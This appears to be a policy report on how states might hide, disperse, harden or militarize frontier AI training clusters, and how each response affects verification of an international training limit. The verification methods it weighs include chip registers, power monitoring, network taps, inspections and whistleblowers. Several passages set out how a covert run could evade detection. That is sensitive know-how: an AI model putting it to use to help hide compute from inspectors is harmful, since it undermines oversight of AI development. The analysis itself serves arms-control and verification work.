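The longer a covert project takes, the more likely it is to be discovered. Suppose intelligence agencies have a 5% chance of discovering a project in any given month. They would have only a 22% chance of discovering it during a 145-day training run, but if the state also spent two years building the site, the chance over the whole project would rise to 77%. Most of the opportunities to discover it would come before training, when people are ordering equipment, digging and laying cables. A state could remove many of those opportunities by moving chips into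 a building that already had power and cooling.

Weak evidence also adds up once a rival can measure a site's power use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a monitor could recognize training from a facility's electricity consumption, even if the operator tried to disguise it. The monitor could easily miss the hardest cases in any single five-minute reading. But it flagged them several times as often as it flagged innocent facilities, so repeated readings would eventually catch them, and a 145-day run contains nearly 42,000. The method needs a meter at the site, though, so someone has to find the site first.

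### What algorithmic progress does to detection

These estimates all assume today's chips and algorithms. Besides the roughly threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Together, these trends would cut the power needed for a given capability by a factor of 4.8 each year. A model that takes 28 megawatts to train today would take about 6 next year and little more than 1 the year after. It would fall below 10 megawatts, where satellite detection becomes unreliable, in about eight months. A model that now takes 280 megawatts would reach that level in a little over two years.

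An agreement that restricted research would slow this down. Rahman assumes that algorithms would still improve by 50% a year under a regime like the MIRI draft's. If chips became no more efficient, the power needed for the 28-megawatt model would take about two and a half years to fall below 10 megawatts. That would give inspectors more time, but a rule based on the size of a training run would still have to become stricter to keep the same capability out of reach.

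In a race, this algorithmic progress would help open clusters as well as hidden ones. A state with a small secret cluster could train last year's frontier model more cheaply, but its rivals would use the same algorithms on far more chips and stay ahead, so concealment would be a serious disadvantage. If the rivals had stopped under an agreement, a small hidden cluster might be enough to take the lead. A hidden cluster would therefore be most valuable to a state when others were keeping to a limit, which is also when its discovery would do the most damage to the agreement.

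Training a frontier model still takes chips, even with better algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that researchers can trace the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and that about a million might remain unaccounted for after a closer look. Many of those probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has cataloged, but a million chips would be enough for 50 clusters of 20,000. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in two years the same chips could supply 450 clusters, each able to train a model as capable as one that takes 20,000 chips today.

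## Do threats push AI programs under military control?

A state that cannot bury or hide a training cluster can still put it under military protection, and guards can keep inspectors out as effectively as burying it would. But armed forces were already getting involved in AI before anyone bombed a data center, so growing military control does not prove that threats caused it.

### Signs of militarization

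Outsiders rarely know who really directs an AI project, but they can look for five signs:

- military ownership or funding of the building or its chips
- a location on or beside a military base
- air defenses dedicated to the site
- secrecy rules that cover the site or its staff
- a legal claim by the state on part of the computing power

Signs of military control often appear separately. Stargate UAE is near an air base, but it is a commercial project. Russia's decree claims 10% of private data centers' capacity but does not station soldiers in any of them.

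Two American projects that would look alike on a satellite image also differ in whether they reserve computing power for the military. The U.S. Army announced in *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) that two companies would negotiate to build commercial data centers at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. In return for the land, the Army will get a dedicated share of the computing power for AI-driven weapons and decision systems, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Air Force has also offered land on its bases, but the Air Force Test Center told bidders in *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* that the data centers would mainly serve commercial customers, and that the Air Force neither required nor guaranteed that it would use them.

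### How military use can make a data center a lawful target

Under the laws of war, attackers may target only military objectives. A data center becomes one if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. In *Clouds of war* (2026), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) explains that a data center serving both civilians and armed forces may meet this test. Having backups elsewhere does not affect whether it does.

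Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* adds that a company's contract with an army does not make all its buildings lawful targets, because the building under attack must itself serve the armed forces or be about to. If there is doubt, the attacker must presume that the building is civilian. A data center can be a target if it is now training or updating military AI, but not merely because it trained a military model before the war. A cluster training a general-purpose model that both soldiers and schools will use is a harder case, and an attacker could argue that the model's planned use is military.

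Once a building qualifies as a military objective, its civilian customers may lose much of their protection. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not separately weigh damage to the civilian parts of a building if it cannot attack the military parts alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees and would count harm to purely civilian servers. A missile will usually damage both military and civilian servers, so under the US and Israeli view, a small military tenant could expose the other customers' hardware to attack.

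Moffet and Travers (2026) write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that a data center may also be a military objective because it stands inside a secure military area, for instance to process data close to the forces that need it. An air-defense battery is itself a military objective, so a government that puts one next to a data center places a lawful target beside the servers, even if they remain civilian.

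These rules affect threats to enforce a limit on training. A civilian project to build superintelligence could be extremely dangerous without contributing to any current military action, so a rival might struggle to legally justify bombing it. If the owner responded to the threat by moving the project onto a military base and giving the army some of the chips, the rival would have a better legal case. The owner would then have more reason to fear an attack and to want military protection.

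How much this feedback matters depends on whether attackers care about the law. In *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, doubts that Iran or Russia does. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the Amazon sites did any military work. Cloud companies do not publish customer lists or say where they run each customer's work.

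Tech Policy Press reports that Iranian state media said the sites were legitimate targets because the American military used AI systems hosted by Amazon, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. There is no public evidence that these particular buildings hosted that work. As Just Security points out, American rules generally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on military premises. A company's military customers can therefore give an attacker a pretext for hitting even buildings that those customers don't use.

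The law also gives states a reason to keep military work out of civilian data centers, because governments must take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from attacks. UNIDIR leaves open whether this requires strict physical separation, while Moffet and Travers say it does. South Korea built a separate data center for its defense ministry, so a North Korean attack on it did not affect civilian services. But *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that many technology companies cannot yet physically separate military and civilian data. They often use software to keep the data apart but hold both kinds on the same machines.

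### Proposals to defend data centers

Since the Gulf strikes, American analysts have proposed several protections. Harding wants the government to declare that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, and to meet the first test with "decisive force". She also suggests that the government share more intelligence with the companies and act as a backup insurer. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, call data centers "key terrain" that commanders must plan to defend.

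The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses for AI data centers by 2030. That is a small sum for a whole country, given that Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, estimates that a single one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $75 billion.

Congress is considering a bill that would let private operators of high-risk sites, after federal training, detect and stop drones that pose a credible threat. Operators are currently responsible for securing their sites but often lack the legal authority to take these measures, according to CBS News. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill, the *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), in April, and a House version followed in June. It names nuclear plants and parts of the power grid. Cotton says AI data centers could also qualify if the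 Department of Homeland Security designates them, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers*.

Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objects that the bill would give a sovereign power to companies with little public accountability. Inspectors might still find a company with its own jammers and nets easier to deal with than an army. The bill would do little against cruise or hypersonic missiles.

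Governments have adopted few of these ideas. Both versions of the bill went to committee and appear to have gone no further. Before the strikes, Congress had passed narrower counter-drone measures in the defense act for fiscal 2026. That act also created a committee to assess foreign AI developments and risks to infrastructure, and the committee must report by January 2027. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, noted in August that the Pentagon had not extended the thinking behind Golden Dome, its planned missile defense system, to AI data centers. No American government has publicly adopted Harding's proposed declaration. The UAE's plans for interceptors go further than anything the United States has announced for its own data centers, which is unsurprising given how close the UAE is to Iran.

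### Did threats cause the military's involvement?

The Army announced its choice of companies for Fort Bliss and Dugway 25 days after the first strikes on Amazon, but the competition must have begun before the strikes. The Army linked the projects to a 2025 executive order on faster permits, and its officials spoke of military modernization and staying ahead of adversaries. According to the U.S. Space Force, the Air Force asked on February 23, five days before the war began, who might want to build data centers on its Alaskan bases.

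Much of the rest is older still. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won the Pentagon's main cloud contract, which includes classified work, about three years before the strikes. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any cognitive task. A year later, the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) wrote that the boundary between civilian compute and military command had "effectively vanished" and called for more protection for data centers.

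The government was also asserting control over AI companies before the war, but in a dispute over how the military could use AI rather than how to protect data centers from attack. By February 26, the Pentagon had given Anthropic an ultimatum, and the Associated Press was explaining how the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry, might apply (Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). After Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, the government classified the company as a supply chain risk, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to keep Claude in military systems for up to six more months.

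Military demand explains much of this. The Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to run them, according to DefenseScoop. It wants more highly secure data centers, but it also aims eventually to centralize its supercomputers, which suggests that fear of missiles is not its main motive. However, its next cloud contract should let AI keep working in contested areas without relying on a few fixed sites, according to Balents.

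Competition and fear of espionage matter too. In a model of national AI strategy by Clancy and Naugle, a rival's growing AI power leads a state to put more electricity, water and skilled workers into its own AI, and the rival may then try to damage those resources. Competition can therefore make threats of attack and state involvement grow together. Fear of espionage probably helps explain why the House considered limits on Chinese, Russian and Iranian technology in military data centers. The Pentagon opposed the limits because they could raise costs and discourage companies from working with it, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Congressional Restrictions Would Limit AI Development, Pentagon Claims* (2026).

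These causes should leave somewhat different traces:

| Cause | What a state would be likely to do | Where or when it would show most |
|---|---|---|
| Military demand | Buy or reserve computing power | Where forces need AI |
| Competition | Fund larger clusters and speed up permits | After a rival's advance |
| Fear of espionage | Vet staff and ban foreign equipment | Where valuable models and secrets are |
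| Fear of strikes | Add air defenses, harden or disperse sites | Within an enemy's reach |

Air defense is the clearest sign that a state is responding to the threat of strikes, but it does little to keep inspectors out. Clearances and secrecy rules hinder inspections more, but a state may adopt them because it fears espionage or does ordinary classified work, even if no one threatens to bomb it. Australia, for example, had decided before the Gulf strikes to put its new top-secret cloud in undisclosed locations. After the strikes, the Lowy Institute warned that keeping a site's location secret does not make it resilient. The effects of cyber or covert sabotage threats are harder to separate from those of espionage, since a state would vet its staff to guard against both.

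Unlike the other causes, strike threats can make a company depend on the state for protection. A company can screen its own employees and sell computing power to an army while staying independent of it, but it cannot run a national missile defense. If it needs one, the state may want something in return. RUSI, for example, asks what the foreign owners of data centers would owe a government that had to protect them. A threat could therefore give the military a role in a project it previously had no part in.

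Researchers could look for this effect by comparing countries within easy reach of a hostile neighbor with more remote ones. Suppose the share of large AI data centers under military guard rises from 10% to 40% in the exposed countries and from 10% to 30% in the remote ones. If the two groups are otherwise similar, exposure accounts for about 10 points of the 30-point rise. The true effect of threats could be larger, because a threat to strike frontier training anywhere would also alarm the remote countries. To help determine what worried officials, researchers could also check budget requests, the criteria for choosing sites, and whether the guards left once a threat had passed.

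### Why inspections are harder under military control

A data center on a military base is close to other classified work. At Dugway, for instance, the Army tests defenses against chemical and biological weapons. Chinese inspectors who went there to count chips might learn about that work, so an American government with nothing to hide about AI could still refuse to admit them. This is an example of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

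Military work inside the data center creates a different problem, because a closed military section could hide a frontier training run even if inspectors accounted for every chip elsewhere on the site. Suppose a one-gigawatt site reserved 10% of its capacity for the army and closed that part to inspectors. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the closed part would hold about 71,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 40 days. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train.

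Staff may also become harder to question. Employees with security clearances can face prosecution for revealing what they know, which makes whistleblowing riskier and interviews less useful. A government might also have good reason to conceal some engineers' identities to keep them safe. Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection from attack while they directly participate in hostilities, and Hickey and colleagues warn that an enemy might apply this rule to engineers who refine AI models for choosing military targets.

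Finally, officers can refuse to let inspectors in, as guards at Iraqi military camps did in 1991. An international agreement could make refusal a violation, but a government could defend the refusal as ordinary military secrecy, and other countries might struggle to prove otherwise.

Military control does not always rule out inspections. Under the New START treaty, Russian and American inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases until 2020. They mainly counted missiles, bombers and warheads, which is easier than establishing what thousands of chips have been computing. State control could even remove one obstacle, since a government can open its own site without overcoming a company's objections. On American federal land, the government may keep inspection rights over a private data center, and leases on Army bases can run up to 50 years, according to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory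 Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026). The Fort Bliss and Dugway leases were still under negotiation when the Army announced its choices. A clause allowing future international inspections would be much easier to add before the Army signs than decades into a lease.

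## What would each response do to the methods of verification?

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors have to verify that declared data centers do only what their owners report and that no undeclared ones exist. They can inspect a declared site inside a mountain much as they would any other, as long as the owner lets them in. Inspecting declared sites would not reveal an undeclared one.

Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheater will pick the violation least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would detect 95% of forbidden training runs at declared sites but only 30% of those at hidden ones. A state that wanted to cheat would use a hidden site, so better checks at declared sites would not help. If fear of attack led the state to hide its sites more carefully, and detection there fell from 30% to 15%, the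 chance of catching it cheating would halve.

### What the main studies assume

Baker and colleagues consider violations that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own if states built it fully: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. After reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts, they found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But they expect a determined state could get around the layers that depend on hardware until engineers make much more progress.

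Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will on all sides and a cheater prepared to spend billions of dollars. In late 2024, they thought that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers and counting chips, but that chips able to report their own location securely were at least two years away.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately considers a hard case for verification. It assumes that developers can split training among small data centers with little loss, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. It concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

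Harack and colleagues therefore already assume two of the responses to strike threats. They assume that training is split among small sites, which is dispersal, and that facilities are under military control, which is a problem largely because military work is secret. If they are right, neither response would make verification impossible, although both would make it slower and more expensive. Their four assumptions do not include a state having hidden a large stock of chips.

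### Declarations, registers and chains of custody

A government could declare its data centers without any new technology, by listing their addresses, owners and capacity. Dispersal would make the list longer, and military control might reduce some entries to just an address. Concealment would make the list false, and no one could tell from the list alone.

Hardening could make governments more willing to declare their sites. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a rival could use declarations to choose targets but suggest states could reduce that risk through deterrence and shielding. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

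A register of individual chips would be more useful than a list of buildings. Scher and Thiergart think states could set one up in less than a year. Inspectors would check it by picking chips at random and looking for them. If an owner had secretly moved 1% of its registered chips, inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the register listed 100,000 chips or 10 million. If the owner had moved 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Dispersal would not change these numbers, but inspectors would have to travel to more buildings.

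A register lists where chips are now. Inspectors could also verify their chain of custody, the record of who has held each chip from the factory until its destruction. Comparing records from different stages can reveal that chips are missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The comparison suggested that about 50,000 chips were missing but didn't show where they had gone, and nobody has proved in court that they went to China.

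An attack on a data center would break the chain of custody too, as the uncertainty over Yandex's supercomputers suggests.

### Chips that report on themselves

Many chips already have a feature called secure boot, which is meant to stop them from running unapproved system software. Approved software could record every job a chip performed and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. Inspectors could then compare these records with the owner's declarations. The UK AI Security Institute has used related features to run confidential safety tests on AI in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

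Timing a chip's replies to signals from servers around the world could also prove roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometers from the server. This method would appeal to a government that fears attack, because it can show that a chip is still in the country without giving its exact address.

Dispersal and hardening would barely affect these methods, because each chip sends its own reports and can still do so by cable from underground. The main problem is security. Baker and colleagues recount that a graduate student with a laptop broke into one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. If today's AI chips turned out to be too insecure, states might have to replace millions of them, and 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart instead suggest sealing existing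 chips in tamper-proof enclosures with a small, secure processor. They estimate that the enclosures would take one to two years to develop and another year to make and install, but someone would first have to find the chips.

Some designs go further, with chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new license. This is one of the few technical methods that could defeat concealment, since a hidden chip would soon become useless. But it only works on chips that had this license lock before anyone hid them. Armies would also be reluctant to rely on chips that a foreign inspector might be able to switch off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which would reduce that danger, but armies might still object.

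### Network taps and power sensors

Inspectors could instead attach their own equipment to a data center. A network tap copies some of the data that passes between chips or in and out of the building. Inspectors can then rerun a random sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust, and see whether the results match. Harack and colleagues propose building a whole data center, checked by both sides, that could rerun secret work without revealing it.

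Power sensors help inspectors check that the declared jobs account for everything the chips did. If those jobs should have used 90 megawatts and the site drew 100, the owner would have to explain the other 10. These measurements are imprecise, which matters more when the limit on operations is lower. If inspectors at a site with 100,000 H100s could account for all but 5% of the work, the unexplained share would be equivalent to the work of 5,000 chips, which could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in five months. That is 25 times the limit in the MIRI draft, but a quarter of a limit of 10^26.

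Newer designs try to reduce how much the two sides have to trust each other's hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors record a timestamped hash of all the traffic entering and leaving a data center. A hash is a short code that does not reveal the data it was computed from, but if the data center's owner later substitutes different data, the code will not match. If asked, the owner has to show that its declared jobs match the recorded traffic.

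The designers of such systems acknowledge that their methods do not cover undeclared compute. The fingerprinting paper puts it "fully outside of the scope of this work". *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on another system for declared sites, calls hidden data centers "a very important, upstream problem" and says the solutions will probably be more political than technical.

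Engineers have begun to build some of this equipment. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm is building a pilot that combines network taps and recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarizes Amodo's grades for progress across the field: the algorithms have advanced significantly, but the security of the computers that rerun jobs, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits are all "not on track". Nobody has started systematically trying to defeat the recomputation methods. Harack and colleagues' five years would run from the start of serious effort, and a one-rack pilot is a modest beginning.

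Dispersal would require more taps and sensors, but it would also create traffic for them to detect, because sites that train a model together have to exchange data. Scher and Thiergart propose capping how much data can leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The cap would be high enough for sending text to customers but too low for sharing training updates efficiently. It would need only small changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. However, training methods like DiLoCo can cut communication several hundredfold, so the cap might have to be much tighter than it would have been a few years ago.

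Hardening a facility would not affect the verification equipment inside it, but concealing the facility would make that equipment irrelevant. If the military controlled the facility, taps and sensors would have to work without exposing secrets. Hashes help with this, but rerunning a classified job means putting it on a computer that a rival has helped to build or inspect.

Power companies can also look for hidden sites from outside. The electricity entering a neighborhood should equal what its meters record, apart from small losses, so a large difference suggests an unmetered load. Parshall describes how the Canadian utility BC Hydro used such comparisons against cannabis growers stealing power at up to about 4,000 sites, and cut the theft by more than 80%. A typical site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s with cooling. This method would help a government find a company's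 secret cluster, but not a rival government's.

### On-site inspection

Inspectors need no new technology to count chips, read serial numbers, install cameras or question staff. Under the MIRI draft, training runs that need approval could begin only after both American and Chinese inspectors at the site agreed in writing. The inspectors could examine the code and data but not take any away.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors still can't tell what a declared site is doing, the owner can switch the chips off and inspectors can confirm that they stay off. This crude method would work just as well underground. Koopmanschap and Barten think that because it is always available, monitoring declared chips remains feasible even under a very low ceiling, although it would cost more.

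An underground site may have extra rooms that inspectors never see. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by visiting plants during construction to check them against the design, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers. These visits would be especially valuable in tunnels, where a sealed passage may be hard to find later. If a state let inspectors in only after it had finished digging, they would be less sure that they had seen the whole site.

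Dispersing chips adds far more to inspectors' workload when the sites are small. Rahman reports that the United States and Russia conducted 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities. At that rate, inspectors could visit 20 sites with 5,000 chips each in a little over a year, but they would need almost 350 years if the owner divided the same 100,000 chips into clusters of 16. An AI inspectorate could hire far more people and visit sites at random, but it would still benefit greatly from rules that keep chips in a few large buildings.

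Military control is the biggest obstacle to verification at declared sites. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive places when possible, but a government that moves its chips onto a military base to protect them does the opposite.

### Satellites and aircraft

Satellite imagery is the only method here that needs no cooperation, because a state can photograph a rival's territory from orbit without permission. But Baker and colleagues treat it as a supplement. Inspectors can use it to locate a suspicious building, but it can't show what the chips inside are doing.

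Concealment and dispersal both make sites easier to miss. Hardening a site by tunneling exposes it during excavation but helps hide it afterward. Moving a data center onto a military base leaves the building visible, but analysts may find it harder to tell what it is for, because fences, guards and a large power supply are normal there.

Low-flying aircraft could capture much more detail. Koopmanschap and Barten note that drones and manned planes can photograph objects a few centimeters across and show buildings from the side, but that a government can deny them its airspace. Governments that fear strikes may be less willing to allow such flights. The interceptors and jammers that Emirati officials have considered would be designed to stop unknown aircraft from approaching a data center, so an inspection flight would need an arrangement with their operators.

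### Whistleblowers and interviews

A hidden project can keep inspectors out, but it still needs staff. Baker and colleagues suggest giving employees regular private contact with inspectors, letting them see some of what their employer has declared, and rewarding them for reporting violations. Inspectors could also interview staff and check their answers for inconsistencies. Governments could start such programs quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state.

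The value of whistleblowers depends largely on how many people know the secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Google's Gemini. If each person had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 76% with 287 people and 22% with 50. A state would choose loyal people and watch them, so the real chances could be much lower. AI systems that do research could also reduce the number of people a project needs.

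Dispersal and burial both increase that number. Parshall estimates that a cluster of 16 chips needs about one hands-on repair a year, so a network of 130 such clusters would keep one or two technicians busy full time. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual. Digging a tunnel adds construction crews. Military control, however, makes people less likely to talk, because secrecy laws punish those who do.

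A strike threat may also discourage whistleblowers directly. An engineer who reports a hidden data center may put colleagues' lives at risk if the agreement is enforced by missile strikes rather than inspections or sanctions.

Human sources matter most for finding hidden projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists methods for detecting covert research, including whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence gathering, international search warrants, lie detection and sting operations. Its more technical methods, such as reviewing code and monitoring what is running on chips, apply to organizations and chips that inspectors already know about.

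### How the methods compare

| Method | Readiness | Concealment | Dispersal | Hardening | Military control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site declarations | Ready | Makes them false | More sites to list | Little effect | Fewer details |
| Chip register and chain of custody | Under a year to set up; older chips are hard to trace | Misses chips hidden before it starts | More places to check | Little effect | Owner may refuse checks |
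| Chips that report on themselves | Years away for secure versions | Works only if the feature was already installed | Little effect | Little effect | Armies likely to object |
| Network taps and power sensors | Small pilots | Useless at unknown sites | More equipment, but also more traffic to detect | Little effect | Must protect secrets |
| Grid monitoring | Ready where utilities cooperate | Weak if the state controls the records | Harder as clusters shrink | Little effect | State may withhold records |
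| On-site inspection | Ready | Needs a tip about where to look | Many more visits | Hidden rooms become a concern | Owner may restrict or refuse access |
| Satellite imagery | Ready | Weaker, especially for small sites | Weaker | Reveals digging better than finished sites | Purpose harder to judge |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready, but reliability unknown | Fewer people know | More people know | More builders know | Secrecy laws deter reports |

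Hardening does the least damage to verification in every row of the table, and probably does less than the table shows if inspectors can visit during construction. Military control mostly affects what inspectors are permitted to do, so governments could resolve much of the problem through negotiation. Dispersal can make inspection more expensive, but dispersed sites can still be listed on a register. Concealment is the only response that can defeat several methods at once, and most of the methods that still work against it depend on intelligence or on people willing to talk.

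### How many missing chips are too many?

If the world has AI chips equal to 20 million H100s, and inspectors can find and register all but a small share of them, the missing chips could still be enough for a forbidden training run.

| Share unaccounted for | H100-equivalents | Operations they could perform in five months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 10^27 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 10^26 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 10^25 |
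| 0.001% | 200 | 10^24 |

Even if inspectors accounted for 99% of the chips, the rest could still perform a training run of 10^27 operations. To rule out a run at the MIRI draft's ceiling by counting alone, inspectors would have to find all but one chip in every 100,000. The target also gets harder to meet as the world's stock grows. If the stock doubled to 40 million, an unaccounted-for 0.1% would double to 40,000 chips.

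These figures are a worst case, because they assume that one project controls every missing chip. In practice, many would be broken, sitting in warehouses or listed under the wrong owner. But these innocent cases also make a hidden cluster harder to detect. If they made up 0.5% of the stock, a hidden cluster of 20,000 chips would raise the unexplained share to only 0.6%, and inspectors might not notice.

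Today's records fall far short of this standard. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company, and that it attributed 1.12 million of these to China and about 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Smuggling makes the count less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. That is about 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's. The estimate's 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, partly because nobody knows what share of smuggled chips investigators detect.

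Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Selling them is legal in China, and many are probably doing ordinary commercial work. If China joined an agreement, it could declare them. But their owners might not want to admit how they got the chips, and American inspectors would have no reliable sales records to check the declaration against.

### Why chips hidden early are harder to trace

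Once an agreement is in force, inspectors can register new chips before they leave the factory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three companies make the high-speed memory AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. A state that wanted untracked chips would have to steal registered ones or build a secret factory, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider infeasible today for frontier chips. China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspectors, or this method would leave a large gap.

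Chips made before the agreement have no such starting point. Owners have resold them, moved them between countries and sometimes lost track of them. Companies kept their sales records for other purposes, and a seller who helped to hide chips would have had time to alter the records.

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that if inspectors control the supply of new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when states join the agreement. This is encouraging because the hidden stock could not grow. But it would not disappear quickly, because old chips stay useful for longer when everyone else keeps to a limit.

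The timing of a threat therefore matters. Suppose a country acquires 2 million chips a year and a strike threat leads it to hide 5% of them. If the threat comes two years before the register begins, the country will have hidden 200,000 chips by the time it starts. Even if its rivals withdrew the threat on the day they signed the agreement and every chip made afterward was registered, those 200,000 would still be missing from the register. The country's leaders might also be afraid to admit they had hidden them. If the same threat came after the register began, the country would have to divert chips that already had serial numbers and known locations.

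Smugglers, armies and companies that distrust their own governments all have reasons other than threats to build up untracked reserves of chips. An agreement would therefore have to deal with some missing chips even if nobody had ever threatened airstrikes.

### Would verification fail or only get worse?

Defenders of strike threats can reply that a large hidden project leaves evidence when it buys chips, powers them and employs people to run them. Rahman calculates that a developer who evaded the MIRI draft's rules would need about $441 million to train a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and argues that financial and procurement intelligence is well suited to detecting such spending. Rahman concedes that no single method would catch a determined state, but expects the combination to make covert projects visible again. The argument is stronger for companies than for large governments,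 which can easily hide $441 million in a military budget.

Epoch AI's study of smuggling supports the idea that separate traces can be combined. It estimated the number of smuggled chips first from evidence about exports and then from evidence about sales inside China, getting about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates are reasonably close for an illegal trade, although both depend on uncertain assumptions. Catching one smuggler can also expose years of earlier shipments. But the study could only estimate a total, and an inspector looking for a hidden cluster needs to know where the chips are.

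Concealment could weaken verification without defeating it. Suppose inspectors have five independent ways of detecting a hidden project, each with a 30% chance of success. Together they have an 83% chance of detecting it. If concealment cuts each method's chance to 15%, the combined chance falls to 56%. The real figure could be lower, because the methods may not be independent. A government hiding its own project may control the power company, the customs service and the employer, so one order could defeat several methods at once.

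Whether 56% would be enough depends on what the cheater stands to gain and lose. Parshall cites a standard rule for inspections, under which a rational state cheats only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain from cheating is three times the penalty, the chance of being caught has to reach 75% to deter cheating, so 83% would be enough but 56% would not. However, a strike threat changes both the chance of detection and the penalty. If it tripled the penalty, the gain and the penalty would be equal, and any chance above 50% would deter cheating. The threat could then weaken verification and still discourage violations.

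That result depends on the threatened state believing it will be punished only if it cheats. It also leaves the other parties less able to tell whether the threat has worked. If the state cheated anyway, it would have a 44% chance of escaping detection instead of 17%, and a rival could not bomb a site it had not found.

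## Can threats and inspections be designed so that openness is safer than hiding?

The evidence that reassures a rival can also show it where to attack. In Iraq in the 1990s, information that UN inspectors had gathered to find banned weapons apparently helped the United States choose what to bomb.

### How inspection files became targeting files

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of banned weapons. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reports that more than 7,000 inspectors served on it over seven years. When Iraq hid its programs well, UNSCOM turned to American intelligence for help.

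In 1996 and 1997, UNSCOM inspectors in Iraq carried commercial equipment that picked up the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that they passed the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. Scott Ritter, who led the investigation of Iraq's concealment, said his team threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety. But he also said that the United States took over the eavesdropping in March 1998, according to press coverage archived by Global Policy Forum. *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that American officials then gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts about weapons and kept the rest.

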